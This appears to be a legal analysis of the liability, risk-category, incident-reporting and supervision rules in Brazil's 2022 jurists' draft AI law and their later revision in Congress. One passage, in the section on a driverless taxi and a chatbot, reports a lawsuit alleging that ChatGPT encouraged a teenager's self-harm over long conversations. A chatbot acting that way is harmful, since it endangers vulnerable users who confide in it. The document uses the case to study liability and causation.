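# Civil liability and enforcement in the Brazilian jurists' draft AI law of 2022

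## The commission, its draft and the legal terms it relies on

In December 2022 a commission of 18 Brazilian jurists gave the Federal Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress, a draft law on artificial intelligence. Many of its 45 articles apply before any harm occurs. They give rights to people affected by AI systems, such as the right to an explanation of a decision, and require those who build or use the systems to test and document them. Other articles apply after something has gone wrong, including a three-article chapter on civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm. Later chapters require reports of serious incidents and provide for a supervisory authority that could impose sanctions and authorise regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of innovative systems under set conditions). The draft never became law, but the AI bill now before Congress grew out of it.

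### Who wrote the draft, and why

At the start of 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it. Senator Styvenson Valentim had written bill 5.051/2019 and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo bill 872/2021. Bill 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had already passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Senate joined the three bills on 3 February 2022. On 17 February the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created the commission at the suggestion of Senator Eduardo Gomes (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*). The commission was to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text to replace all three bills.

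Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) documents the commission's membership and working methods and contains the draft. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was the rapporteur, who leads the drafting. The other members included Claudia Lima Marques, a leading scholar of consumer law; Miriam Wimmer, a director of the federal data protection authority (ANPD); and Danilo Doneda, a data protection specialist who died shortly before the work ended. His colleagues dedicated the report to his memory.

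The commission's members were lawyers, and most of the technical knowledge came from outside. Over four days in April and May 2022, the commission heard more than 50 speakers in twelve panels, including computer scientists and industry representatives. One panel dealt with civil liability, another with supervisory arrangements, and a third with sandboxes and similar tools. An international seminar followed in June, and the final report also surveys the regulators of 31 OECD countries. The commission originally had 120 days to report. The Senate added another 120 in July, and the commission reported on 6 December, one day before the extended deadline.

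In the statement accompanying the draft, the commission set two aims: to protect the individual, whom it regarded as the most vulnerable party, and to give companies enough legal certainty to innovate. It denied that these aims conflict and sought to meet both by tying regulation to risk, with heavier duties for systems that can ruin someone's life. It graded compensation rules in the same way, so liability depends heavily on a system's risk category.

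### The bill in Congress

Pacheco filed the draft as bill PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. He made only cosmetic edits to articles 27 to 43, which hold the rules on liability, incidents, supervision, sanctions and sandboxes, such as correcting the order of items IV and V in the list of sanctions. A temporary committee, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, then rewrote the text, and the Senate passed the new version on 10 December 2024 with four senators voting against. This version dropped the draft's own liability rules in favour of existing law. It reached the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 and has been there since. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote and made progress conditional on talks with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com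 Senado*. Amendments by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, so a prior deal would avoid another round of negotiation. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The government made AI regulation one of its priorities for the end of the year, as Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported on 19 November. Four days later, in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso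 ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026), the columnist Matheus Leitão described the bill as still stalled and attributed the delay to an organised group of deputies who side with the large technology platforms.

### Providers and operators

Article 4 of the draft defines the two parties who can owe duties under it. A provider (*fornecedor*) is a person or organisation, public or private, that develops or commissions an AI system in order to place it on the market, or use it in its own service, under its own name or brand. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the system. An operator (*operador*) is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

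When a hospital buys a program for reading X-rays, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the operator. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model and runs it on its own loan applicants is both. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay is neither, though the company behind the chatbot is a provider. The draft has no separate category for a firm that only imports or resells a system, so a court would have to decide whether such a firm "uses" the system for its own benefit.

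Three terms are easy to misread. The draft groups providers and operators together as *agentes de inteligência artificial*, or "AI agents". These are always people, companies or public bodies, not software agents, the programs that carry out tasks on their own. The draft's "operator" acts for itself, whereas an "operator" in Brazil's data protection law processes personal data on another's behalf. In the Consumer Defence Code, Brazil's consumer protection statute of 1990, *fornecedor* covers anyone who supplies goods or services commercially, so the hospital in the example is an operator under the draft and a *fornecedor* under the Code.

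### The risk categories

Article 13 requires providers to carry out a preliminary assessment to classify the risk of every AI system before it reaches the market or enters service. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk must record its reasoning, and the draft expressly links this record to later questions of liability. For general-purpose systems, which have no single intended use, the assessment must include the purposes the provider indicates. Providers have an incentive to understate the risk, because a lower grade means lighter duties. The draft addresses this mainly by letting the supervisory authority reclassify a system.

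**Excessive risk.** Article 14 prohibits three kinds of system outright:

- systems that use subliminal techniques with the aim or effect of leading people to behave in ways that endanger their health or safety;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of specific groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end;
- "social scoring" by public bodies, meaning a universal score based on people's behaviour or personality that governs their access to goods, services and public policies.

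The ban on social scoring applies only to public bodies, and only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate", so a government could argue that its own scheme is legitimate and proportionate.

Article 15 restricts, but does not ban, continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces for public security, typically by police cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database. Police could use it only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. Even then, they could use it only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, search for victims or missing people, or respond to a crime in progress.

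A system is **high-risk** if someone uses it for any of the fourteen purposes listed in Article 17. Four concern physical safety: safety devices in critical infrastructure such as traffic control and electricity grids, the dispatch of emergency services, autonomous vehicles, and health care. Another four concern access to education, employment, essential public and private services, and credit. The remaining six are biometric identification and five state functions: the administration of justice, criminal investigation and public security, the analysis of crime data, investigations by administrative authorities, and migration and border control.

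The drafting is uneven. Autonomous vehicles count only when their use could endanger people, but the health entry covers "applications in the area of health" with no such condition. Read literally, it includes a program that books clinic appointments as well as one that recommends surgery.

The test also depends on how someone uses a system, which fits awkwardly with an assessment the provider makes beforehand. If a small firm uses a general-purpose chatbot to sift job applications, a purpose the provider never indicated, that use is high-risk on the wording of article 17 because recruitment is on the list, whatever the provider wrote in its assessment.

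Article 18 allows the supervisory authority to add new cases to the lists of high and excessive risk if they meet at least one of nine criteria. Some criteria are fairly demanding, for example that the possible harm is irreversible or that a similar system has already caused damage. Others are very broad, such as that the system could negatively affect a person's use of a service. The authority would first have to consult the public and any sectoral regulator and analyse the impact of the change. But because the liability rules depend on the risk category, each addition would change who has to prove what in court without a vote in Congress.

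**Everything else.** The draft has no name for the remaining systems and defines them only by exclusion. A spam filter or a translation tool would normally belong here. Systems that recommend content or target advertising online would too, because neither kind is on the list in article 17. This is more surprising, since the commission's own statement names both among the ways AI already affects people every day.

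The draft sets some duties of transparency, data management and security for every AI system. For high-risk systems, it adds technical documentation, automatic logs of operation, reliability tests, measures against bias and an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a structured study of the system's risks and the steps taken to reduce them. A court that wants to know why a system failed will also need these records.

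### Three bases of liability

Brazilian law already has three ways of deciding who pays for harm, and the commission chose among them rather than creating a new one. An example without AI shows how they differ: a factory's boiler explodes and damages the house next door.

Liability ordinarily requires proof of fault. Under articles 186 and 927 of the Civil Code of 2002, a person who unlawfully harms another through intent, negligence or imprudence must compensate them. The neighbour has to prove the damage, that the boiler caused it, and that the factory was at fault, for instance because it skipped its inspections. Fault is often the hardest of these to prove, because the factory holds the evidence.

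Presumed fault keeps fault as the ground of liability but moves the burden of proof. The neighbour still has to prove the damage and the causal link. The court then presumes that the factory was at fault, and the factory must pay unless it shows that it took proper care. A factory with complete inspection records may well be able to show this. In 1963, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court applied presumed fault to employers in Súmula 341 (a short statement of settled case law), which covered the wrongful acts of their employees. The Civil Code of 2002 went further and made employers liable for those acts even when they were not at fault themselves.

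Under strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), the defendant's care is irrelevant. Once the neighbour proves the damage and the causal link, the factory must pay even if it inspected the boiler every morning. The factory can still dispute that its boiler caused the damage, or show that an outside event did. Causation therefore remains part of the claim, and it can be difficult to establish with a complex AI system.

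Two existing rules of strict liability matter for AI. The sole paragraph of article 927 of the Civil Code imposes strict liability where a statute says so, or where the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates a risk to the rights of others. The Code does not list such activities, so judges decide case by case. Running driverless taxis would probably qualify, but using software to schedule a dentist's appointments almost certainly would not. Many other uses, such as hiring tools and credit scores, will remain uncertain until the courts rule. The draft's list of high-risk purposes can be read as an attempt to settle the question in advance for AI.

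The other rule, in articles 12 and 14 of the Consumer Defence Code, makes manufacturers and importers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and service suppliers strictly liable for harm from defective services. A product or service is defective when it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect of it. The supplier is not liable if it proves that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. The Code also protects bystanders injured by a defect.

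The consumer institute Idec (2024), commenting on a later version of the bill, described the Code as imposing strict liability wherever a consumer relationship exists. That is right as a general rule, but the Code makes an exception for self-employed professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who are personally liable only for fault. The more important limit is that the Code requires a consumer relationship. It covers a customer whose bank's AI system wrongly blocks an account, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's software has to rely on the Civil Code and either prove fault or persuade a judge that automated hiring is a risky activity.

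## Who pays for harm: strict liability and presumed fault

The draft's chapter on civil liability fills less than a page. Article 27 sets out who pays and on what basis, article 28 lists the defences, and article 29 deals with consumers. The scheme is simple, but the wording doesn't settle what the victim still has to prove or whether the victim can collect the whole sum from one defendant, and either question could decide a claim.

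Under article 27, a provider or operator that causes harm must compensate for it in full, with no upper limit. This includes financial loss and *dano moral* (non-material harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation), whether suffered by one person or a community. The system's degree of autonomy is irrelevant, so a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the software made the decision on its own. The draft also does not allow the software itself to be held liable. According to the final report from Senado Federal, Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, who spoke about Portuguese and European law at the commission's international seminar, called that idea tempting but thought lawmakers should reject it.

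The basis of liability depends on the risk category. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, providers and operators are strictly liable to the extent of their participation in the harm. For all other systems, the court presumes they were at fault, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise. A bank whose faulty credit score led to someone being refused a mortgage would have to pay compensation however careful it had been, whereas a company whose translation tool caused harm could avoid liability by proving it had taken proper care.

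### What the victim still has to prove

The reversed burden of proof almost certainly covers only fault, not causation. The draft presumes the fault of "the agent causing the damage", which assumes the victim has already shown who caused it. A victim's lawyer could argue that the reversal must also cover causation, because presuming fault already shifts the burden on fault. But the strict liability paragraph contains no reversal, so this reading would help the victim of a spam filter prove causation but not the victim of a driverless car, which the commission can hardly have intended. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure does give judges discretion to shift the burden when one side would find proof excessively difficult.

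In a comparison of the draft with the Senate text, the civil law professor Caitlin Mulholland describes a São Paulo case (Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*). A professional voice-over artist sued a shopping centre's retailers' association, claiming that its advertisement used his voice without permission. The association had used Microsoft's Azure software, and the trial judge dismissed the claim because the voice was AI-generated. In October 2024 the state's Court of Justice annulled that ruling and ordered experts to compare the voices. The draft would have presumed the association's fault, because voice generation is not on the high-risk list, but the artist would still have faced his main problem, which was to show that the voice was his. Mulholland points out that a victim can hardly prove by ordinary means that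 a recording was in a model's training data.

### One defendant or several

Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects a job applicant. A court puts the loss at R$100,000 and attributes 70% of it to the provider and 30% to the employer. Hiring is a high-risk use, so both are strictly liable. The applicant's compensation depends on whether the phrase "in the measure of" limits each defendant's debt to its own share.

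| | Each owes only its share | Both are jointly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | The applicant collects R$70,000 from the provider and R$30,000 from the employer | The applicant collects R$100,000 from either one, which then recovers the other's share |
| The provider is insolvent | The applicant gets R$30,000 | The employer pays R$100,000 and cannot recover R$70,000 |
| The employer is insolvent | The applicant gets R$70,000 | The provider pays R$100,000 and cannot recover R$30,000 |

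Mulholland reads the phrase as imposing proportional liability, which is the more natural reading of the words alone. Under the Civil Code, joint liability arises only from statute or agreement. But article 27 begins by requiring full compensation, and the Civil Code makes people who cause harm together jointly liable. A court could therefore apply the phrase only to how the defendants divide the compensation among themselves. The phrase is also missing from the paragraph on presumed fault, so if it means separate shares, people harmed by the riskiest systems would be less protected against an insolvent defendant than people harmed by other systems. The commission's explanatory statement repeats the phrase without explaining it.

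At the commission's hearing of 13 May 2022, Nelson Rosenvald of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies observed that victims often cannot tell whether a system's designer, trainer or seller is responsible (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). This supports joint strict liability, which lets victims sue any of the three and leaves the defendants to argue about fault afterwards. If each defendant is liable only for a separate share, someone must establish the percentages before the victim is paid, and the draft does not specify who.

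### The defences

Article 28 gives defendants two defenses, which they must prove. They can show that they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, which would protect a company whose name a fraudster had put on someone else's program. Or they can show that the harm came exclusively from the victim or a third party, or from a *caso fortuito externo*, an unavoidable event outside the risks of their business. Brazilian courts already hold banks liable for many frauds by outsiders because they regard fraud as a risk of banking. By the same reasoning, a software bug or an ordinary cyberattack would probably not excuse an AI company. Because the victim's conduct must be the exclusive cause, a victim who was partly careless keeps the claim, though the Civil Code allows the judge to reduce the award.

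Companies would lack two other defences. The Consumer Defence Code lets a supplier prove that its product had no defect, but article 28 does not. The provider of a high-risk system would be liable for harm even if the system worked exactly as designed. Following good practice would not be a defence for these systems either. Ivar Hartmann, another speaker at the hearings, called strict liability on its own the worst path, because unpredictability is inherent in AI. He proposed exempting companies that met specific good-practice duties. The draft accepts evidence of good practice only for lower-risk systems, where proof of care rebuts the presumption of fault. Article 28 does not list this third defence, but without it presumed fault would amount to strict liability.

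### Where existing law is already strict

Article 29 keeps consumer claims under the Consumer Defence Code, "without prejudice" to the rest of the draft. Rosa's *Inteligência artificial e responsabilidade civil no Brasil* (2022) reports from the rapporteur's presentation of 1 December 2022 that the commission had left the Code's joint liability unchanged. Consumers could therefore recover the whole sum from one supplier, however article 27 applies to other claimants.

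Presumed fault adds little for customers, because the Code is already stricter, or against public bodies, because the Constitution makes them strictly liable. It is mainly useful in claims between strangers over activities that are not especially dangerous. For example, if a newspaper's translation software turned a foreign report into a false accusation against someone, the newspaper would have to prove that it had checked the text.

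In some cases presumed fault could leave victims worse off than they are now. Industrial robots are not on the high-risk list. If one injures a factory visitor today, a judge might well hold the factory strictly liable under article 927 of the Civil Code, which covers activities that are risky by nature. Under the draft, the factory could argue that the newer and more specific law replaces that rule with presumed fault. The draft includes a clause that protects the Consumer Defence Code from this argument, but none that protects article 927.

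The Consumer Defense Code makes doctors personally liable only for fault. The draft, however, classifies health applications as high-risk, so a doctor who follows a diagnostic program's advice could become strictly liable as its operator. Article 29 does not settle which rule applies, because it keeps the Code's rules and applies the draft's as well.

### A driverless taxi and a chatbot

If a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, the company that developed the driving system is strictly liable as provider and the taxi company as operator, because the taxi counts as high-risk. The pedestrian has to prove the injury and that the taxi caused it, but not what went wrong inside the car. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the commission's seminar that identifying the failure may be practically impossible with so many sensors, chips and programs. He thought that making the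 manufacturer liable could be a heavy economic burden but would at least guarantee the victim some compensation. The companies could still avoid liability by proving that the pedestrian's own conduct was the sole cause.

The pedestrian could also sue under the Consumer Defence Code, which protects bystanders, but would then face the question of whether there was a defect, a question the draft's strict liability avoids. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, another seminar speaker, doubted that a machine's wrong decision is a defect, since nobody calls a mistaken human decision defective.

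A private owner who uses an autonomous car for a family outing is not an operator, because the definition excludes personal use. The provider remains strictly liable, but a claim against the owner depends on general law. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a civil law professor and practising lawyer, told the May hearing that the Superior Court of Justice already holds owners of ordinary cars strictly liable for a driver's negligence, even when they have only lent the car. She expected courts to treat owners of autonomous cars the same way.

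A case in which a chatbot is blamed for a suicide is much harder. Mulholland discusses the lawsuit that a teenager's parents brought against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that, over months of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged their son to harm himself. OpenAI expressed regret and acknowledged that its safeguards can fail in long exchanges. The draft would not govern a Californian case, but a similar one in Brazil would test its liability rules.

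A general-purpose chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so by default the company would be presumed at fault unless it showed that its testing and safeguards were adequate. If people used the chatbot for mental health support, the parents could argue that it was a high-risk health application. If it exploited a teenager's vulnerability so as to induce dangerous behaviour, article 14 would ban it outright. The parents may not need either argument, because the user was probably a consumer and the Code makes the company strictly liable if the service was defective. Brazilian courts generally treat even free online services as consumer services.

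Under any of these rules, the parents must still prove causation, and the company would answer that the death was exclusively the victim's own act. That act was not the exclusive cause if the conversations contributed to the death, but proving that they did is the hardest part of the case. Mulholland argues that traditional theories of causation assume a fixed chain of events, whereas a chatbot generates its answers from probabilities. The draft has no rule presuming causation, but she suggests that courts presume it when the defendant created a risk and the harm is a typical result of it.

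### Whether to legislate at all

The commission wrote these articles against the advice of its own liability panel. According to the transcript from Senado Federal, all four speakers at the May 2022 hearing criticised bill 21/2020 for making fault the normal basis of liability for AI. Three of them also opposed having any liability rules in the bill.

Anderson Schreiber, a professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, compared a single liability regime for AI to a single regime for every use of medicine. He thought existing law could handle AI in principle, and that a statute would be useful only if it dealt with many specific situations, in which case liability would dominate the bill. Guedes called it reckless to include liability in the bill. She argued that special statutes tend to get liability wrong because specialists in another field write them, and she preferred to see how the European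 debate developed. Mulholland said that legislating on liability would be harmful, that the Consumer Defence Code, the Constitution and article 927 already provided mature rules, and that grading liability by risk was premature in Brazil. Rosenvald was more open to legislating. He thought an adaptable list of high-risk activities could supplement article 927 and limit judges' discretion.

None of the four panellists was trying to protect companies from strict liability. Asked whether it would discourage innovation, Mulholland recalled that people had predicted the same of the Consumer Defence Code in 1990 and that industry had developed anyway. The panel also favoured compulsory insurance, which the draft does not include. Schreiber and Guedes warned that the details would take time to work out.

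By the end of the session, Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, said it was clear that liability rules should stay out of the bill. Less than seven months later, the draft included a chapter of them. The commission gave its reasons in one paragraph of the final report from Senado Federal. It wanted a regime that covered both providers and operators, made them pay in full for harm regardless of the system's autonomy, and followed the grading by risk used in the rest of the draft. This argument from consistency does not answer the panel's main objection, that existing law was enough. The commission had some support. Barbosa had told the seminar that legislators needed to create new cases of strict liability or redefine the old ones, and Gustavo Camargo had argued at the hearings for tying liability to risk.

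The draft's two tiers partly address the complaint about a single regime, but Guedes's objection still applies. She had said it would be absurd to put the developer of a fully autonomous car and the developer of an app that merely recommends treatment under one rule. The draft puts both under the same rule because both are on its high-risk list.

The design resembles one that the European Parliament recommended in October 2020, with strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. The Parliament's proposal was narrower. It dealt with operators, set maximum amounts of compensation, and covered non-material harm only if it was significant and led to a verifiable economic loss. Barbosa criticised the last condition as a misunderstanding of non-material harm, and warned that the maximum amounts could be far too low when one system harms many people. The draft has neither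 limit. Camargo and Rosenvald both referred to the European text at the hearings, so the commission knew of it, and Rosa describes the draft as in line with it. But the commission's explanation of the liability chapter does not mention the European text, and the similarity alone does not prove influence.

### What the Senate put in its place

The Senate text of December 2024 has five articles on liability and creates no new basis for it. Article 35 leaves consumer claims under the Consumer Defence Code, and article 36 leaves other claims under the Civil Code and special legislation. In choosing the regime, the judge must consider the system's autonomy and risk, the nature of the parties, and whether the law already has a regime for them. Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage in the litigation, or if the way the system works makes proof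 excessively onerous. Article 38 keeps participants in sandboxes liable, and article 39 preserves liability rules in other statutes, such as environmental law.

Mulholland now regards this as a step backwards. She argues that the Senate restated the obvious by referring judges to the existing codes, and left them to work out the rules case by case, with contradictory results. Article 37 does not define how much technical difficulty is enough, which may favour victims who can afford experts. She also argues that the draft's tiers pushed companies to assess and document risks in advance, and that dropping them serves the economic interests opposed to stricter liability. She infers this last point from the text and offers no evidence of lobbying over these articles. Her point about incentives is only partly right. The prospect of paying for all the harm would give companies a reason to prevent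 it, but the draft's duties to assess and document risks come from other chapters and apply whether or not anyone sues, and good records are no defence to strict liability.

In 2022 she recommended much the same solution she criticises here. Her aim has changed less than her view of how to achieve it. At the hearing she already wanted strict liability as the general rule, and she expected article 927 to provide it. But she conceded even then that courts had seldom applied that article, which is a good reason to doubt that judges will use it for AI without further instruction.

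The argument for relying on general law instead is that it is more flexible. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, whom Mulholland quotes, argued in 2019 that new questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions. They thought judges could usually find an answer in the values of the existing legal order, and that legislation was for cases where it was indispensable. General law also avoids the mistakes that come with a fixed list. For example, the draft would have moved the factory robot from probable strict liability to presumed fault.

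The Senate's version is better for some victims and worse for others. The voice-over artist would gain, because the reversed burden of proof in article 37 covers every requirement of liability, including causation, whereas the draft's probably covered only fault. If the draft provided for separate shares, victims of an insolvent company would also gain, because the Civil Code's joint liability would apply instead. Mulholland counts the loss of proportional shares as a defect, although the draft protected victims less on this point. The rejected job applicant is the clearest loser, because the draft would have made the employer and the provider strictly liable from the outset. The Senate text returns the applicant to the Civil Code's uncertain rules and offers at most a reversed burden of proof under article 37.

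## The supervisory authority and the reporting of serious incidents

The draft gives control of the risk categories to a "competent authority", a federal body that would also write the detailed rules, inspect companies and receive reports of serious incidents. Because the draft ties liability to risk, this authority would influence the outcome of lawsuits. Article 32 leaves the choice of body to the executive, and Brazil has yet to settle it in law.

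### The authority's powers

Article 33 makes the authority the central body for applying the law. Sector regulators such as the Central Bank keep their own powers, and article 34 requires the authority to coordinate with them through a permanent forum. The draft has no rule for resolving disagreements between the authority and these regulators. If the Central Bank accepted a way of testing credit scores for bias that the authority considered inadequate, the term "central body" suggests that the authority would prevail. But a bank could reasonably argue that a duty to coordinate lets neither regulator overrule the other.

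Rule-making is the authority's widest power. It would decide how people exercise their rights, what an algorithmic impact assessment must contain, how often companies must update it, and how to certify high-risk systems. It could set lighter requirements for small companies and startups. Article 16 also requires it to regulate excessive-risk systems, which is odd, because article 14 bans most of them and article 15 requires a federal law for the rest. Perhaps the commission wanted someone to define terms such as "subliminal techniques". Before issuing any rule, the authority would have to consult the public, hold a hearing and analyse the rule's likely impact (article 35). This procedure comes from a 2019 statute on regulatory agencies, which normally requires at least 45 days of consultation.

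The authority's inspection powers have gaps. It could investigate and punish breaches, and it would receive the impact assessment of every high-risk system. It could also demand details of the data behind a public body's system at any time, but the draft does not expressly give it the same power over companies. Nor does the draft provide for audits by the authority itself.

The authority could also settle a case by agreement with a company, and hear petitions from people whose complaints an operator had failed to resolve in time. Because the petition rule mentions only operators, a rejected job applicant could use it against the employer but not against the company that built the hiring program, which may be the only one able to fix the program.

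### Changing a system's risk category

Article 13 lets the authority reclassify an individual system after giving notice, and order an impact assessment to help it decide. If it finds the system high-risk, all the duties for high-risk systems apply, and the provider risks a penalty if its own assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. Article 18 lets the authority add a whole type of use to the lists, after the consultations described earlier.

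Either step can change the liability standard. If the authority added industrial robots to the high-risk list, for example, a factory whose robot injured a visitor could no longer avoid paying by proving that it took proper care.

The draft has no rule for injuries that occurred before the change. A court would probably not apply a new entry on the list to them, because the factory could not have known of it. Reclassification is different because high risk depends on use, so a hiring program that its provider wrongly graded as low-risk was high-risk all along. A judge could apply strict liability to its earlier rejections, arguably without waiting for the authority. Article 13 does not limit the direction of the change, so the authority could also lower a system's category without having to consult the people who would then lose the benefit of strict liability.

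### Why the draft names no body

The commission's explanatory statement gives no reason for leaving the choice to the executive. The most likely reason is that Article 61 of the Constitution allows only the president to propose laws that create ministries and other public bodies. The Supreme Federal Court also applies this rule to laws that give executive bodies new functions. Brazilian lawyers call a breach of the rule a *vício de iniciativa* (defect of initiative), and the president's later signature does not cure it.

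Congress had run into this rule in 2018, when President Michel Temer vetoed the articles of the data protection law that would have created ANPD, because Congress had no right to initiate them. He then created the authority himself by provisional measure. One of ANPD's directors sat on the commission, so the jurists almost certainly knew of the precedent.

Leaving the supervisory authority unnamed reduces the constitutional risk but does not remove it. Article 32 still assigns thirteen functions to a federal body, and a company challenging a fine could argue that only the president may propose a law that does this.

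### One regulator or many

According to the Senado Federal's final report, most speakers at the commission's 2022 hearings preferred to leave AI to the regulators of each sector, though some of these speakers also wanted a body to coordinate the regulators.

Fernando Filgueiras, a professor at the Federal University of Goiás, made the fullest case for this in the hearing of 13 May (transcribed by Senado Federal). He argued that the state regulates business models that use AI rather than the technology itself. On his view, the competition authority should therefore deal with pricing algorithms that collude and the Ministry of Justice with policing systems, with something like a national AI council coordinating them. Andriei Gutierrez, speaking for a digital industry association, agreed and proposed an intergovernmental committee, since one regulator might otherwise be too strict and another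 too lax. Crisleine Yamaji of the banking federation feared that banks would face two supervisors for the same conduct.

Ivar Hartmann wanted an independent agency specifically for AI and thought a decentralised approach could not work. Virgílio Almeida, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, doubted that a new agency could recruit enough qualified people in a field where companies compete for them.

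Raquel Lima Saraiva of IP.rec, a research institute in Recife, opposed a new authority because she thought it would have nothing to enforce. Bill 21/2020, then under discussion, contained no real obligations or sanctions. The jurists' draft contains both, so this objection no longer applies, but her practical doubts still matter. She thought a new authority might be hard to fund, and that ANPD was an imperfect choice because AI raises many questions unrelated to personal data. She preferred a council with equal representation for government, companies, civil society and academics, and better-trained courts.

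Foreign speakers at the commission's seminar were also divided. David Vladeck described how the United States leaves AI to specialists in each sector, whereas Irina Orssich defended the European Union's single set of rules for all sectors. Marc Rotenberg, Maria Paz Canales and Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem were more concerned with the supervisor's independence. The explanatory statement does not use the commission's survey of OECD regulators to draw any conclusion about which body Brazil should choose.

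Of the proposals made at the hearings, the draft comes closest to that of José Renato Laranjeira of LAPIN, an internet policy research group, who suggested a central regulator that coordinates the others. This is a sensible compromise on the number of regulators, but the draft does almost nothing to make the central regulator independent. Any federal body, including a department inside a ministry, would meet the definition, and the draft does not guarantee the regulator's directors fixed terms or give it a budget or staff. Since the high-risk list includes state functions such as criminal investigation, the executive would choose, and could later replace, the body that supervises its own systems.

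Leaving the choice of authority to the executive could also cause delay. The law would take effect one year after publication, but the executive would have no deadline for designating the authority. People could still sue in the meantime, but nobody would receive incident reports or impose fines.

Rafael Zanatta of the research association Data Privacy Brasil told the May hearing that some problems were more crucial than the choice of authority. He pointed to poorly funded civil society groups, corporate lobbying and the need for people who can carry out technical investigations. Naming a regulator in the statute would not by itself have solved these problems.

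### From an unnamed authority to ANPD

The Senate rapporteur's text of April 2024 still let the executive designate the authority, and it placed sector bodies such as the Central Bank under a central coordinator. In its comments on that text, ANPD (2024) proposed itself as the most suitable coordinator. The Senate agreed, and its December text creates a national AI governance system, the SIA, in which ANPD coordinates other executive bodies (Congresso em Foco, *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*). The system also includes self-regulatory organisations and specialists (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024).

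The Senate brought back the constitutional problem by naming ANPD in a bill that a senator had filed. The government responded with its own bill, PL 6.237/2025, which reached the Chamber of Deputies on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br (2026), which brings together government, companies, academics and civil society, explained that the government wanted to avoid a defect of initiative. The three ministers who signed the bill's supporting statement said more blandly that the executive should propose how to organise itself for the work ahead. Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, reproduces both the bill and the statement.

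The government's bill uses the same acronym for its system as the Senate text but changes who is in charge. A new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), made up of the heads of up to five ministries and the head of ANPD, is at the top. ANPD writes general binding rules. Existing sector authorities regulate AI in their own fields, and ANPD has full powers over activities no sector authority covers. Two committees, one representing society and business and the other made up of experts, give advice.

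This improves on the draft in terms of capacity. ANPD already exists and, as Marques Junior notes, has become a regulatory agency. The bill also lets ANPD and the sector authorities order audits of high-risk systems, which fills a gap in the draft. Independence is more doubtful. Ministers could outnumber the regulator five to one on a council that approves strategic guidelines for regulation, and the council must consult the regulators but need not follow their advice. The council cannot add to the high-risk list itself, though it can require the regulators to consider additions.

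Under the Senate text, sector authorities would also take over most decisions about risk categories, and ANPD would decide only where there is no sector authority. They would have to weigh the probability and severity of harm along with seven criteria, whereas the draft allows a use to be added to the list if it meets any one of nine. They would also have to give companies a transition period, which the draft does not require. These decisions would matter less in court than under the draft, because the Senate text has no liability tiers.

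CGI.br welcomed the shared arrangement and spent most of its note arguing for a seat on the committee for society and business. In a separate note, it was more critical of the Senate text, objecting that article 12 makes the preliminary risk assessment optional although the rest of the law depends on knowing a system's risk. It proposed a compulsory but simple assessment, with easier versions for smaller firms. The objection is a good one, because a regulator could punish a false assessment under the jurists' draft but has nothing to check if a company never makes one. CGI.br also wanted to delete article 77, which leaves content moderation systems to separate legislation and so puts them outside the AI regulators' authority.

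PL 6.237/2025 was still a proposal when CGI.br commented on it in January 2026, and it could do little without the main AI bill, which is stalled. For instance, it would let ANPD decide the format of incident reports, but the duty to report incidents has to come from the main bill.

### What companies would have to report

Article 31 of the jurists' draft requires providers and operators to report serious security incidents to the authority, such as a risk to life or physical safety, an interruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The list is open-ended, and the duty applies to systems in every risk category. A risk to life must be reported even if nobody is hurt. The Portuguese word *segurança* means both safety and security, and the examples suggest that the article covers ordinary malfunctions as well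 as cyberattacks.

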